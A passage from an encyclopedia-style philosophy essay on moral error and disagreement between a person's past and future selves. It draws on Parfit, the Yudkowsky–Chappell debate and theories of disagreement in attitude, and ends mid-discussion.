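# Moral error and moral disagreement between a person's past and future selves

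## How a person's moral views can change

Few people hold at 60 every moral view they held at 20. Someone may come to condemn a practice she once took part in, or accept one she once condemned. A value change is any change over time in what a person considers right, good or worth caring about. Some value changes correct a mistake, some introduce one, and others only replace one set of values with another. The difference matters to a person who wants to know whether she has learned something or merely drifted, and to one who must decide how much the opinions of her future self should count now. Philosophers study value change through metaethics (what moral judgements are and whether they can be true), the theory of practical reason (what people have reason to do) and formal epistemology (the study of belief using probability).

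### One change, four histories

Suppose Mara believes at 30 that eating meat is permissible and at 50 that it is wrong. The change alone does not show whether she has improved, and it could have happened in several ways.

- She learned new facts. At 30 she supposed that farm animals barely suffer. Over the years she read about farms and slaughterhouses, and about what pigs and chickens can feel.
- She followed an argument. She had always condemned cruelty to dogs, on the ground that dogs feel pain and fear. One day she saw that this ground covers pigs as well.
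- She changed her company. She made new friends, most of them vegetarians, and after a few years meat began to repel her and she began to call it wrong. Nobody gave her a reason that she had not already heard at 30.
- She took a drug. Her doctor prescribed it for something else, it altered what she feels about animals, and her verdict on meat followed.

People's moral views probably change most often when the people around them change. The essay *Choosing for Changing Selves I* cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi which suggests that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they have joined.

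In the reverse case, Mara is a vegetarian at 30 who thinks eating meat is wrong, and at 50 she thinks it is permissible. She may have learned that animals suffer much less than she had believed. Perhaps she noticed that she had never objected to growing wheat, although the harvest kills field mice, and decided that her reasons for accepting those deaths also apply to the deaths of pigs. Or she may have started spending time with people who enjoy eating meat, or taken a drug that blunted her sympathy.

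Reversing the example tests whether readers are judging how the person's view changed or which view the person ended up with. In both versions, the person's view about meat changes in the same way, after a change of company. A reader who calls the original change an awakening and the reversed one a surrender to the crowd is therefore judging the resulting view. Readers may reasonably have their own view about meat, but they cannot use it as evidence that one way of changing one's mind is better than another.

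Eating meat is a suitable example because informed people disagree about it. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* covers 1,785 philosophers who answered an online questionnaire in 2020. Of those who took a position on eating animals and animal products, 48% accepted or leaned towards the view that eating both is permissible in ordinary circumstances, about 26% that eating only animal products is, and 18% that eating neither is.

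It can still be fair to suspect one direction of change more than the other, provided that the suspicion rests on a distorting factor such as self-interest and not on a prior verdict about meat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) lists self-interest among the factors that distort moral judgement, since people tend to resist a view on which their own conduct is wrong. Self-interest gave Mara a motive to keep her view while she ate meat, and to change it once she was a vegetarian if she missed bacon.

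### Correction, corruption and mere change

A person is in moral error when she holds a moral view that is mistaken by a standard she is answerable to. This definition leaves open what that standard is, since theories differ. A *correction* is a value change that removes a moral error. A *corruption* is a value change that introduces a moral error or damages the person's moral judgement. In a *mere change*, neither the earlier nor the later view is mistaken. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes a person who is fairly indifferent to the prospect of raising a child but comes to value it above almost everything else once the child arrives. This is likely a mere change, since it is hard to find a mistake in either view.

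In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Parfit (1984) gives an example of damaged judgement from outside morality. He remarks that many poets make worse and worse selections in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. Such a poet has lost the ability to tell his good poems from his bad ones, and he will go on choosing badly until he recovers it.

These definitions sort changes by their result, whereas Mara's four histories sort them by their cause. A change's history alone doesn't determine which label applies. Suppose for now that there is a fact about whether eating meat is wrong. If it is wrong, Mara's change removed an error in all four original histories, including the one involving the drug. If it is permissible, her change introduced an error in all four, including the one in which she read carefully. A good history may still make a good result more likely, but that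 is a different claim and needs its own defence.

A change can also be both a correction and a corruption. A drug might bring Mara to the right verdict on meat but leave her disgusted by so many harmless things that she can no longer judge much else. Or she might go from thinking that animals do not matter at all to thinking that killing a hen is as bad as killing a child. If both views are false, the change corrects one error and introduces another.

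Kitcher (2012) asks of whole societies whether the history of ethics leaves room for some kind of objectivity, or whether we must see it as a sequence of "mere changes". One can similarly doubt whether any of the changes in a single person's moral views are corrections.

### Changing one's mind and ceasing to care

People also stop caring about things without concluding that they were wrong to care. Parfit reports that between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted most of all to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. When he was older he no longer had this desire, but he had not decided that poetry was any less important or worthwhile. No one can care about everything that is worth caring about, and a person's concern can move from one worthy thing to another without any judgement that the new one deserves it more.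 Parfit contrasts this with losing a desire because one now rejects the value judgement or ideal it rested on.

Parfit draws the distinction while attacking a theory of rational self-interest. One version of that theory holds that each person has most reason to do whatever will best fulfil all of her desires throughout her life. Parfit asks what this implies about past desires. He imagines that for fifty years his two strongest desires are that Venice survive and that he be one of its saviours, and that he pays regularly into a Venice Preservation Fund. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about the city, with only a few years left to live. If desires count by their strength and duration, regardless of when he has them, the two old desires may outweigh everything he will want from now on. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying, although he has no wish to pay and never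 will again.

A defender of the theory can reply that a person may ignore the desires she lost by changing her mind. Parfit finds this plausible, except in the minority of cases where the person regards her change of mind as a corruption. But the reply does not cover the would-be poet, who has rejected nothing. If past desires count, he has a strong reason to write poems now, and Parfit thinks that most of us would find this hard to believe. (He also argues that the reply gives the theory no help once a person foresees holding ideals that she now rejects.)

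As Parfit first tells it, the Venice story fits either kind of loss. The new passion may have convinced him that old buildings matter less than he thought, or it may have taken up all his attention. His payments stop in both cases, so someone looking at his bank account could not tell which had happened.

Mara has changed her mind in all four histories, because at 50 she judges eating meat to be wrong and at 30 she did not. In the histories with the new friends and the drug, however, she has no reason for the new judgement. Mara would resemble the poet if she had campaigned for farm animals at 30 and switched to prison reform by 50, while still thinking the old cause as good as ever. If that counts as a value change at all, it is a mere change.

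Parfit also distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that are not. A person who wants to swim when the moon rises, for example, may want this only if she still feels like swimming then. Moral views are seldom like that. When Mara the vegetarian thinks at 30 that eating meat is wrong, she thinks it would still be wrong at 50, whatever she then believed. Her later view therefore conflicts with her earlier one and is not just a change of mood.

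### What the metaethical positions imply about Mara

Whether Mara was mistaken depends partly on which of her values changed. A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something she values as a means to it. If Mara at 30 already cared for its own sake that animals should not suffer, then her reading changed only her instrumental values, because she came to value avoiding meat as a means to an end she already had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many public disputes are of this kind, such as when people take opposite sides on the death penalty because they hold different beliefs about its effects. The argument from dogs to pigs is harder to classify. She may have widened a terminal concern, or discovered that it was already that wide. Her friends, or the drug, may have given her a new terminal value. The theories disagree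 about how someone can be mistaken about terminal values, though all of them can explain mistakes about means.

An *objectivist* holds that values can be right or wrong about a truth that does not depend on the person who holds them. Moral realists are objectivists because they believe that such independent moral facts exist. On this view, Mara has given two incompatible answers to the same question, just as if she had once denied that the Earth is more than four thousand years old and now accepted it. One of her answers is false, but she cannot work out which from objectivism alone.

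A *subjectivist* holds that values depend on the valuer's own attitudes. In the crudest version, to call an act wrong is to report that one disapproves of it. Mara then spoke truly both at 30, when she did not disapprove of eating meat, and at 50, when she did, so none of the histories contains a moral error unless she misread her own feelings. Another version takes her claim to be about what her own moral standards permit, which is roughly how some relativists understand it. In that case, the Mara who condemned cruelty to dogs because they feel pain could have been mistaken at 30, since the standard she already held may have ruled out what she was doing to pigs. Other subjectivists appeal to *idealisation*, and define what a person should value as what she would value if she were better informed or more coherent. On this definition, Mara could also have been mistaken in the history of new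 facts.

*Expressivists* hold that moral judgements express attitudes or plans rather than describe moral facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* illustrates the variety of expressivist views with the sentence "Petal ought to avoid eating too much". An emotivist thinks that the speaker is venting her disapproval of Petal's eating, and a prescriptivist that she is issuing a command. A follower of Allan Gibbard, who analyses moral judgement as the acceptance of norms, thinks that she is expressing her rejection of the norms that allow it. On any of these readings, Mara is now against eating meat and was not before. Her two attitudes clash because they support different choices about whether to buy meat, even though neither describes anything.

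Quasi-realists, of whom Simon Blackburn is the best known, want to show that Mara can say she was *mistaken* at 30 even if she is an expressivist. They try to explain, in expressivist terms, why people may speak of moral truth, knowledge and error.

Mara's argument about dogs and pigs is an obstacle for expressivism. She reasoned roughly that if hurting dogs is wrong, then hurting pigs is wrong, and that since hurting dogs is wrong, hurting pigs is wrong too. On the expressivist view, she expresses disapproval when she asserts "hurting dogs is wrong". But she expresses none when the same words follow "if", and a person who saw no harm in hurting dogs could accept that conditional. If the words mean different things in the two places, the argument rests on an ambiguity and establishes nothing. Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem, after the logician Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach,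 who pressed it in 1965. An expressivist who cannot solve it can describe Mara's attitudes before and after the argument, but cannot explain why the argument was a good one.

None of these positions has the field to itself. In the PhilPapers survey 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. A finer question, with 1,024 answers, gave these figures:

| Position | What its holders think | Accept or lean towards |
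|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | Moral facts are a kind of natural fact | 32% |
| Non-naturalism | Moral facts are of a kind of their own | 27% |
| Constructivism | Moral truth depends on what suitable agents would accept or are committed to | 21% |
| Expressivism | Moral judgements express attitudes or plans | 11% |
| Error theory | Moral judgements aim at moral facts, and there are none | 5% |

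An account of moral error that only a realist could use would be useless to at least a quarter of the people who study the question, though a headcount does not show who is right.

### Three separate questions

People arguing about a case like Mara's often fail to distinguish what moral error is, how anyone could recognise it, and whether a person should defer to a later view before she holds it.

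A definition of moral error specifies what standard Mara could have failed to meet at 30, whether an independent truth, her own standards, or the values of an improved version of herself. Knowing the standard might not help her find out whether she failed to meet it. A convinced realist, for example, may have no idea which of her moral beliefs are false.

The history of a change in moral view is evidence that can help a person recognise an error. At 50, Mara can ask whether her view changed because of her reading or a prescription drug, but the answer is not always easy to interpret. Some accounts of moral knowledge give emotion a useful part, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, although its influence on moral judgement is commonly treated as a distortion. Mara's new friends may have swept her along, or they may have cured her of a habit of looking away. Even the drug may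 have lifted a numbness. Her age alone does not help her decide, because people sometimes grow wiser and sometimes lose their judgement, and Parfit doubts that assuming either is generally more likely to be justified.

Deference means adopting someone's view, in this case a later self's, because they hold it. Suppose a reliable forecaster tells Mara at 30 that she will think eating meat is wrong when she is 50, and tells her nothing else. She does not know whether books, an argument, new friends or a drug will change her mind, so she cannot examine how her view changed, as her older self can. Even if she had a complete theory of moral error and good tests for recognising it, she would still have to decide whether the forecast gives her any reason to stop eating meat now.

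## The argument that moral error is not the same as moral disagreement

On the crudest subjectivist view, Mara spoke truly about meat both at 30 and at 50, and her two selves do not contradict each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argued in an August 2008 exchange with the philosopher Richard Chappell that tying morality to the valuer does not require giving up moral error and moral disagreement together. He held that a person can be wrong about her own morality even if nobody disagrees with her, and that two agents can pursue entirely different things without either being wrong.

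### Chappell's objection

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good*, claimed that goodness consists only of such things as truth, happiness and sentient life. People's minds label these things "good", which makes them seem to have an extra property that, in his view, does not exist. He described his theory as real and objective but not universal. Whether a child is safely off the railway tracks does not depend on anyone's feelings, and getting the child off the tracks is the kind of thing he means by "good". A different sort of mind might care about something else.

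One commenter complained that this defines about six billion kinds of rightness, one for each person. Chappell turned the complaint into an argument. If Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't, Chappell thinks any adequate theory must allow that they disagree. But on Yudkowsky's account, as Chappell reads it, Bob's statement is true if and only if Bob's own norms prohibit abortion, and Chappell supposes nobody would dispute that they do. When Sally calls abortion right, she means that her norms permit it, which may also be true. On this reading, Sally has changed the subject, as if Bob had said "I am hungry" and she had replied "No, I'm not". Since people do disagree about morality, Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky must be analysing something else.

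The objection assumes that Bob cannot be wrong about what his own norms prohibit, and that his norms and Sally's are separate subjects. Yudkowsky disputed both assumptions, but his case against the first is much stronger.

### A morality that one has to work out

His reply comes to this:

1. Two people disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and at least one of them could be wrong about it.
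2. A person's morality is a compact specification that he has to work out, and not a list of verdicts that he can read off.
3. So Bob can be wrong about what his own morality prohibits.
4. Bob's specification and Sally's are probably similar enough for the two of them to be talking about the same thing.
5. So Sally can contradict Bob, and if she does, at least one of them is mistaken.

Yudkowsky explained what he meant by a specification in his next post, *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* (2008). Someone looks at a rectangle of pebbles and counts 19 along one side and 103 along the other. She goes home and works out that the rectangle contains 1,957 pebbles. She had all the information she needed when she left, but did not yet have the answer. Yudkowsky compared her to a person who sees someone whipping a slave but concludes that slavery is wrong only after going home and imagining himself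 in the slave's place.

A short specification can also have more consequences than anyone could list. Yudkowsky's example is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a small table of rules. One such machine has six states and two symbols. A person could describe it aloud in ten seconds, but it writes more than 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it halts. Bob's specification may likewise determine whether abortion is wrong even if Bob has never considered the question or has answered it wrongly.

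Yudkowsky also has to explain what makes a moral judgment wrong, because Bob's brain obeys the laws of nature even when he makes a moral mistake. Suppose a cosmic ray hits a pocket calculator, which then displays 1,959 as the product of 19 and 103. Every particle in the calculator has obeyed physical law, and the result is an error only relative to the question the user took it to be answering. In Bob's case, the question is defined by his specification, which is in his own head but which he cannot inspect. He is in moral error when his verdict differs from the answer to that question.

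A commenter on *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* pointed out a gap in the comparison, which is that we can check a calculator by counting pebbles but can check a moral judgment only against other moral judgments. If 90% of calculators gave 1,967 and there were no pebbles to count, we would have no way to discover that they were wrong. This is a serious difficulty for anyone trying to find out whether Bob is mistaken, but it does not show that he can't be.

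### Four ways for Bob to be wrong

Yudkowsky gives four sources of error in Bob's view of abortion. The simplest is a false factual belief, such as that fetuses are aware of the outside world. If Bob learned that they aren't, he might change his instrumental values, because he would no longer see a ban on abortion as a way to protect beings with such awareness. His terminal values would remain the same.

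Bob may also have reasoned with a confused concept, or missed a valid argument that is hard to find. Suppose he decided what counts as a person while he was confused about consciousness. With a better understanding, he would not have been tempted to define a person in terms of "the beginning of life", and he would now give different general rules about which beings matter for their own sake. Yudkowsky says that this correction changes Bob's *expressed* terminal values, meaning how Bob describes them. The specification he was trying to describe stays the same, just as arithmetic does when someone corrects a sum.

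Then there are influences that Bob himself would reject. Say that his parents brought him up as a Christian and that he now thinks this upbringing should not affect his moral views. Without his knowledge, it still tips the balance when he weighs his values for and against abortion. He believes that his verdict follows from the moral beliefs he stands by, but it is a leftover from childhood. Yudkowsky does not say whether removing the influence would change Bob's terminal values, and it could go either way. Bob might keep the same values and merely weigh them differently, or he might find that something he had claimed to value for its own sake was part of the leftover. The standard here is Bob's own view of which influences are legitimate. The same upbringing would not be a source of error, in this sense, for a man who still approved of it. (Yudkowsky mentions that he and the economist Robin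 Hanson disagree about how far to take Bob's word for what his morals are.)

Lastly, Bob might have a false theory of what makes things right. He believes that God's word determines moral truth and that God has prohibited abortion in the Bible. If he is wrong about the source of moral truth, he has probably adopted many general moral principles that he would otherwise have rejected. Correcting this mistake could change his expressed terminal values on many subjects at once. Yudkowsky assumes that the religious theory is false, but a believer can reverse the example and imagine a Bob who goes wrong because he thinks that God has nothing to do with morality.

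So correcting any of these errors except the factual one could change the terminal values Bob states. On Yudkowsky's account, however, every correction brings Bob closer to what his original morality implies, rather than giving him a new one.

### How Sally can contradict him

Bob's fallibility is not enough to answer Chappell, because Bob could be wrong about his own morality all his life while Sally talked about hers. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that Sally is really claiming that Bob's morality permits abortion, but he finds this psychologically unrealistic. When people argue about abortion, they don't usually see themselves as interpreting each other.

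Instead he imagines how Bob and Sally might describe their dispute if they were far more sophisticated than real people. Each believes that most humans would come to agree with them after learning the same facts and hearing the same arguments, so they believe they share a moral frame of reference. Sally points out that they may be wrong about this, since neither can fully introspect on what they mean by "right". Bob answers that their meanings need only be similar to the third decimal place, or similar in the respects that bear on abortion. They agree to assume they are asking the same question until someone proves otherwise, and on that basis they conclude that at least one of them is mistaken.

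Whether a moral disagreement exists is therefore partly an empirical question. Yudkowsky's *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* illustrates the possibilities with a made-up standard called Enamuh ("humane" spelt backwards), which Bob and Sally consult about how to defuse a bomb. Bob says Enamuh requires them to cut the blue wire, and Sally says the brown one. One of them may have misapplied Enamuh's rules or be mistaken about the bomb's wiring. But they may also be using the name for two different standards, in which case their mistake is using one name for both.

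Larry D'Anna, who commented on Yudkowsky's earlier post, gave a biological reason to expect Bob and Sally to share a standard. He argued that whatever makes humans care about morality is a complex adaptation, so it must be much the same in everyone, even though people have heard different arguments and reached different conclusions. This suggests a good deal of overlap, but it does not show that the overlap extends to abortion. A shared capacity can still produce different results, as it does with language, where humans are all able to learn one but grow up speaking thousands of different ones.

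### Error without disagreement, and difference without error

People can agree on a moral question and still all be in error, because what they agree on may conflict with the specification that each of them has. If everyone in Bob's country, including Sally, shares his false belief about fetuses, nobody there disagrees with him about abortion, but they may all be mistaken. The same holds for a slave society in which nobody has yet reflected on the whipping.

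Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised the reverse case, suggesting that Chappell's point would be clearer with machines than with Bob and Sally. One machine acts only to maximise the number of paperclips, and another only to maximise the number of pencils. The commenter doubted that the machines would have to disagree about any fact. Yudkowsky adopted the example in his reply. The machines do different things and might fight over the same raw materials, but neither is making a mistake. He argues that they could disagree about what *should* exist only if "should" had a meaning that did not depend on any particular criterion, and he thinks nothing would then be left of the word.

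Yudkowsky therefore accepts part of Chappell's argument. If Bob's morality really prohibited abortion and Sally's really permitted it, they would be wrong to think that they disagreed. But he denies that anyone is entitled to assume this about two humans. He considers it extreme to say of someone that "we have nothing to argue about, we are only different optimization processes". (An optimisation process is anything that steers events towards a particular kind of outcome.) He advises against saying it merely because one dislikes someone's arguments.

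Yudkowsky applies this even to psychopaths. A psychopath who feels no concern for others still shares a moral frame of reference with everyone else if, once fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that made him care. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill himself if he learned that brain damage had impaired his concern for others. He allows that some psychopaths might refuse the pill no matter what they learned.

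The pill is a useful example because it separates what a person feels now from what he would endorse. But a psychopath's choice to take it would not by itself show that he and his victims had a moral standard in common, since he might only want to get out of prison or stop losing friends. To show that, he would have to want the pill because he regarded his indifference as a defect. The warning is best read as advice about the burden of proof. It gives people a reason to keep arguing with each other, but it cannot establish that they share a standard.

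### From two people to two selves

Yudkowsky's reply to Chappell is about two people. Applying it to Mara at 30 and Mara at 50 extends it, although he remarks in *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* that people sometimes look back on their own moral judgements and say "Oops!"

The younger Mara corresponds to Bob and the older one to Sally. If they share a specification, they disagree about eating meat, and at least one of them is wrong about what it implies. When Mara learned how much farm animals suffer, she corrected a factual error. When she saw that her reason for condemning cruelty to dogs also applies to pigs, she found an argument she had missed. On Yudkowsky's account, that argument showed how wide her terminal concern already was, rather than widening it, provided that her specification at 30 made her responsive to such arguments.

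Her new friends are an example of the third source of error if Mara thinks that a wish to fit in should not influence her moral views. She may then be mistaken at 50, because her verdict at that age depends on an influence she rejects. But she may also have eaten meat at 30 to fit in with her family, in which case one illegitimate influence may only have cancelled out another. Mara might also have held a false theory at 30, such as that nothing is wrong unless the law forbids it.

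The drug is harder to classify because it may have either distorted how Mara applies her specification, as the cosmic ray distorted the calculator's result, or replaced the specification. If it replaced the specification, her two selves would differ without disagreeing, like the two machines, and neither has to be mistaken.

### Whether "right" stays fixed or moves with the person

Mara needs to know which specification her moral words refer to. If "right" always refers to whatever she values at the time, its reference changes as her values change. If it refers to the specification she has now, its reference stays the same when she thinks about her future.

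Yudkowsky argued for a fixed reference in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), using two imaginary calculators. When someone presses the keys for 2 + 3, the ordinary calculator computes the answer to "What is 2 + 3?" The other computes the answer to "What does this calculator output when someone presses these keys?" Any number it displays is a correct answer to that question. Yudkowsky thinks that people deciding what is right are like the ordinary calculator. They ask, for example, what will save their friends from harm, not what they will decide.

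If the reference moved, Mara could make her diet right by changing herself. If she were a vegetarian who missed bacon, she could take a pill that removed her moral objection to it, and eating it would then be right. Few people would accept that as a solution. A commenter on *Morality as Fixed Computation* replied that people do change their desires to make them easier to satisfy, as ascetics do, and asked whether anyone would turn down a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. But that pill changes only a taste, and Mara could happily take one that made lentils taste like bacon while still refusing the one that removed her objection.

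Yudkowsky offers a way to tell tastes from moral views. He imagines preferring walnuts to almonds and therefore choosing rocky road ice cream over almond praline. If he came to prefer almonds, it would be right for him to choose the praline, so his reason for choosing rocky road depends on his preference. Mara can test her view about meat by asking whether cruelty to pigs would be fine if she came to think it was. If she says no, she is using "wrong" with a fixed reference, even though her brain, like everyone's, produces the answer.

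Fixing the reference in this way allows Mara to be in error, but it does not ensure that her two selves disagree. Suppose the drug gave her a new specification, and the reference of her word "wrong" at 50 is fixed to that one. Each self can then speak truly when she condemns what the other permits, which is Chappell's problem about Bob and Sally within a single life. Chappell later made the same point about a version of himself with the desires of a serial killer, who would speak truly if he said "Murder is right" because he would be speaking a slightly different language.

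In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, the philosopher Toby Ord asked Yudkowsky whether a person whose preferences change meant something different by "should" before and after, or was incorrect at one of those times. He also asked whether it matters if better information caused the change. Yudkowsky answered that a person's starting point includes a specification of how it changes. If she changes in a way her starting point allows, she has made moral progress within the same frame of reference. If an unwanted force changes her, such as someone reprogramming her brain, she has been harmed, her frame of reference is different, and something other than "should" now directs her actions.

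Ord gave the example of Mary, who currently values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would lead her to value everyone's pleasure, and no further argument would then change her mind. He asked which of these values determines what she should do now. Yudkowsky replied that Mary's starting point includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to the arguments, and that the ordinary use of "should" takes that responsiveness into account. On this view, Mary can already be mistaken in pursuing only her own pleasure, even though it is all she currently values.

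So for Yudkowsky, "right" refers to something fixed that includes rules for its own revision. Mara's views can change a great deal while she still means the same thing by "right". The changes caused by her reading and the argument about pigs probably count as revisions under those rules, but a change caused by an unwanted drug doesn't. Whether her friends' influence counts depends on whether her specification at 30 allowed the people around her to influence her morals.

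This answer has awkward consequences. Ord asked what happens if a person approves of the values she will hold later, and once she holds them approves of a third set, but would not have approved of that third set at the start. Suppose that at 30 Mara would welcome an argument that led her to give up meat by 50. At 50 she would welcome another that led her, at 70, to think that killing a hen is as bad as killing a child, a view that horrifies her at 30. Ord wondered whether two good changes had made a bad one. Yudkowsky called this progress, and added that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of modern civilisation. He may be right about the Greeks, but a person could also be slowly corrupted through steps that each seemed acceptable to her when she took them. So her approval of each step is not enough to make the whole series an improvement.

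Yudkowsky also concedes that some people, such as religious fundamentalists, might hold that their values should never change. He insists that responding to factual arguments is always valid, but admits that this is itself his moral judgement. If Mara's specification at 30 forbade all revision, she could not use it to justify her change of mind at 50.

### Disagreement about the most basic values

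Chappell later granted that Yudkowsky's theory accommodates what people ordinarily say about morality better than simple subjectivism does, but he still thought it left out the most fundamental kind of disagreement. Suppose that Bob condemns abortion, Jane defends it, and no further information or argument would move either of them. On Yudkowsky's view they may not be disagreeing at all, but Chappell thinks they plainly are. He argues that two people can share the concept of a reason for action and disagree completely about what gives people reasons.

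Yudkowsky accepts that moral disagreement exists, but he denies that Chappell can use it as an irrefutable premise before anyone has explained what it is. He can also explain why Bob and Jane would seem to disagree even if they did not. Neither can read off his or her own specification, so they can never be sure that they have reached the end of the argument, and it makes sense for them to carry on as if they had a common question. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared them to two children arguing over whether strawberry or chocolate ice cream is better. The children think that they disagree because they wrongly suppose that there is a deep fact about which flavour is better. (An expressivist could say that Bob and Jane disagree in attitude, whether or not their words have a common subject.)

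Chappell instead holds that some facts about what is reasonable have no further explanation. Bob and Jane are both trying to conform to those facts, and at least one of them is failing. A critic objected that this only moves the problem, since Chappell must now say whose standard of reasonableness he means. Chappell replied with an example about belief, in which someone expects the future to be unlike the past and so becomes less confident, each time the sun rises, that it will rise again. Chappell takes it as given that this person is simply unreasonable, and not merely by his or our standards.

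This is probably his best argument. Few people would say that such a person has just changed the subject from what is reasonable to something else. Anyone who accepts that some standards of belief apply to everyone needs a special reason to deny that any moral standards do. Yudkowsky could answer that people who reason like this about the sun soon get things wrong that they themselves care about, whereas the paperclip machine need never do so. But that answer again appeals to the person's own aims, and Chappell would deny that those aims are what make her unreasonable. The dispute depends on whether one accepts unexplained facts about reasons. If Mara's two selves would still differ after hearing everything relevant, Chappell would say that one of them is mistaken, and Yudkowsky would say that they had stopped talking about the same thing.

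### Whether there is one specification to share

Chappell also doubted that Bob has a determinate specification. Which computation a brain performs depends on how one abstracts from its physical details. This is rarely a problem for a pocket calculator, because people designed it to do arithmetic, and one can use that purpose to identify its malfunctions. Nobody designed Bob's moral judgement for a comparable purpose. A commenter on *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* observed that natural selection "designed" humans only to make more copies of their genes, which is not what Bob is asking about when he asks what is right.

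The order in which a person hears arguments could make the problem worse. In the same discussion, Chappell imagined that Bob could be corrected in many ways, each leading him to a different conclusion that he would then keep despite any further argument. Choosing one of these conclusions as what Bob's morality had implied all along would be arbitrary.

Mara's conclusion about eating meat could depend on which of two arguments she hears first. If she first hears that her concern for dogs should extend to pigs, she might give up meat and, when she later learns that harvesting wheat kills field mice, regard those deaths as a regrettable accident. If she hears about the mice first, she might decide that some animal deaths are acceptable in producing food, and the comparison between dogs and pigs might then not trouble her. If both conclusions are stable, her specification at 30 did not settle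 whether eating meat is wrong, so by that standard her change of mind was neither a correction nor a corruption.

Yudkowsky acknowledges in the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation* that hearing valid arguments in different orders might lead a person to different end points. He thinks people need not worry much about this for ordinary human purposes. For a machine that has to work out what someone values, he suggests searching all the orders and looking at how far the results cohere. This suggests a reasonable fallback, on which Mara would be in error to approve of cruelty to dogs if she would condemn it whatever order she heard the arguments in. If her view of meat depends on the order, there may be no error to find. Yudkowsky's argument would then establish that moral error is possible, but cover fewer cases than he hoped.

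Chappell had a related worry that someone, say Bob, could become impervious to argument while holding inconsistent moral beliefs. If nothing can now change Bob's mind, the inconsistency seems to be part of his true morality, and it looks impossible for him to be stubbornly wrong. Yudkowsky could reply that the specification is what Bob started with, and that Bob has since stopped following it. But he would then need a way to tell whether Bob is stubbornly failing to follow his specification or following one that contains the inconsistency, and Bob might behave the same way in both cases.

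Even if Mara has a determinate specification at each age, it may not be the same one. Another commenter on *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* saw no reason why moral evaluations should vary less than other preferences, either between people or within one person from moment to moment. Mara's selves share genes and a childhood, but that does not guarantee that they share a specification. After twenty years, her moral standards may be closer to her friends' than to those she had at 30. The overlap can also vary by subject, so her two selves could disagree about cruelty but merely apply different standards to hens.

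It is hard for Mara to find out whether her two selves were answering the same question, for a reason that comes from Yudkowsky's own argument. If she could read off her specification, she could easily compare the one she has now with the one she had at 30, but then she could not be wrong about it in the way he describes. Her ignorance of it leaves room for error and also prevents her from making the comparison. Yudkowsky says that one can expect two calculators to agree without knowing their circuit diagrams, as long as someone confirms that the diagrams are the same, but nobody can confirm this for Mara's two selves.

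She does have some indirect evidence. If she had come across the facts about farms or the argument about pigs at 30, she would probably have changed her mind then, which suggests that she already had the standard by which she now judges herself mistaken. In the history with the new friends, she had heard all the reasons at 30 and they had not persuaded her. That is some evidence that her friends changed her standard rather than just helping her apply it, although she may not have been listening at 30.

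## What it is to disagree with one's earlier self

At 30 Mara thinks eating meat is permissible, and at 50 she thinks it is wrong, but she never thinks both at once. She may be consistent at each age. If her two views conflict, the conflict must be between a view she has and one she no longer has.

The gap in time does not by itself prevent a person from disagreeing with an earlier self. In *Normative Disagreement for Expressivists*, Bernard (2025) distinguishes the activity of disagreeing, in which people voice their differences, from the state of disagreement, which holds between attitudes even if their owners never meet. In an example he borrows from the philosopher John MacFarlane, the ancient Greeks and the ancient Indians disagreed about whether to burn or bury their dead before any traveller had told them about each other. Mara's selves cannot meet, but they can be in a state of disagreement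 if their attitudes conflict. Yudkowsky thought that disagreement required a shared subject about which at least one of them could be wrong. Other philosophers have tried to explain the conflict in terms of attitudes, plans, or the practice of taking back what one said.

### Moving house

On simple subjectivism, where "wrong" means "I now disapprove", Mara's two selves do not contradict each other. The usual objection, which G. E. Moore raised in 1912, is that the theory turns clear cases of disagreement into merely apparent ones. In a dispute between two people, the theory has this result because "I" refers to a different person in each claim. Mara is the same woman at both ages, so in her case the result comes from "now", which refers to a different time in each claim.

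Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, draws a comparison with two people who do not disagree when one says "I live in Colorado" and the other says "I do not live in Colorado". If Mara said the first at 30 and the second at 50, she would only have moved away. On simple subjectivism, her change of mind about meat is no more a conflict than that.

Dreier mentions a possible defence. Two people standing in different places can disagree about whether something is "here", because in their conversation "here" refers to an area that includes them both. Perhaps "wrong" similarly refers to the standards Mara has at both ages. Her earlier and later selves would then disagree in the history where she learned new facts, since she was applying an old concern about suffering to better information. The defence would not establish a disagreement if the drug gave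 her a new standard on exactly this point. Dreier thinks part of the problem survives all such defences.

### Disagreement in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson argued in 1944 that people can disagree in attitude as well as in belief. They disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, and in attitude when their desires cannot both be satisfied. If one friend wants to go to the cinema tonight and the other to the symphony, they disagree about what to do, even if they agree about what is on and what it costs.

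When Mara reads about farms, she comes to disagree with her younger self both in belief, about how much pigs suffer, and in attitude, about eating them. When her new friends change her mind, she has already heard all the reasons, so her two selves may not differ in belief at all. Stevenson can still say that they disagree, because their attitudes to eating pigs differ.

But desires can conflict without any disagreement. *A Normative Theory of Disagreement* (Bex-Priestley and Shemmer 2017) gives the example of two badminton players who each want to win. Only one can, but they agree that winning is the thing to aim at. Stevenson sometimes added that at least one party must have a motive for changing or questioning the other's attitude. This condition excludes the badminton players, but it also excludes some real disagreements. Suppose Annie thinks that she ought to smoke, and Catherine thinks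 that Annie ought to quit but maliciously hopes that Annie never realizes this. They disagree, although Catherine has no wish to change Annie's mind. The condition also implies that Mara would stop disagreeing with her younger self as soon as she lost interest in what she used to think.

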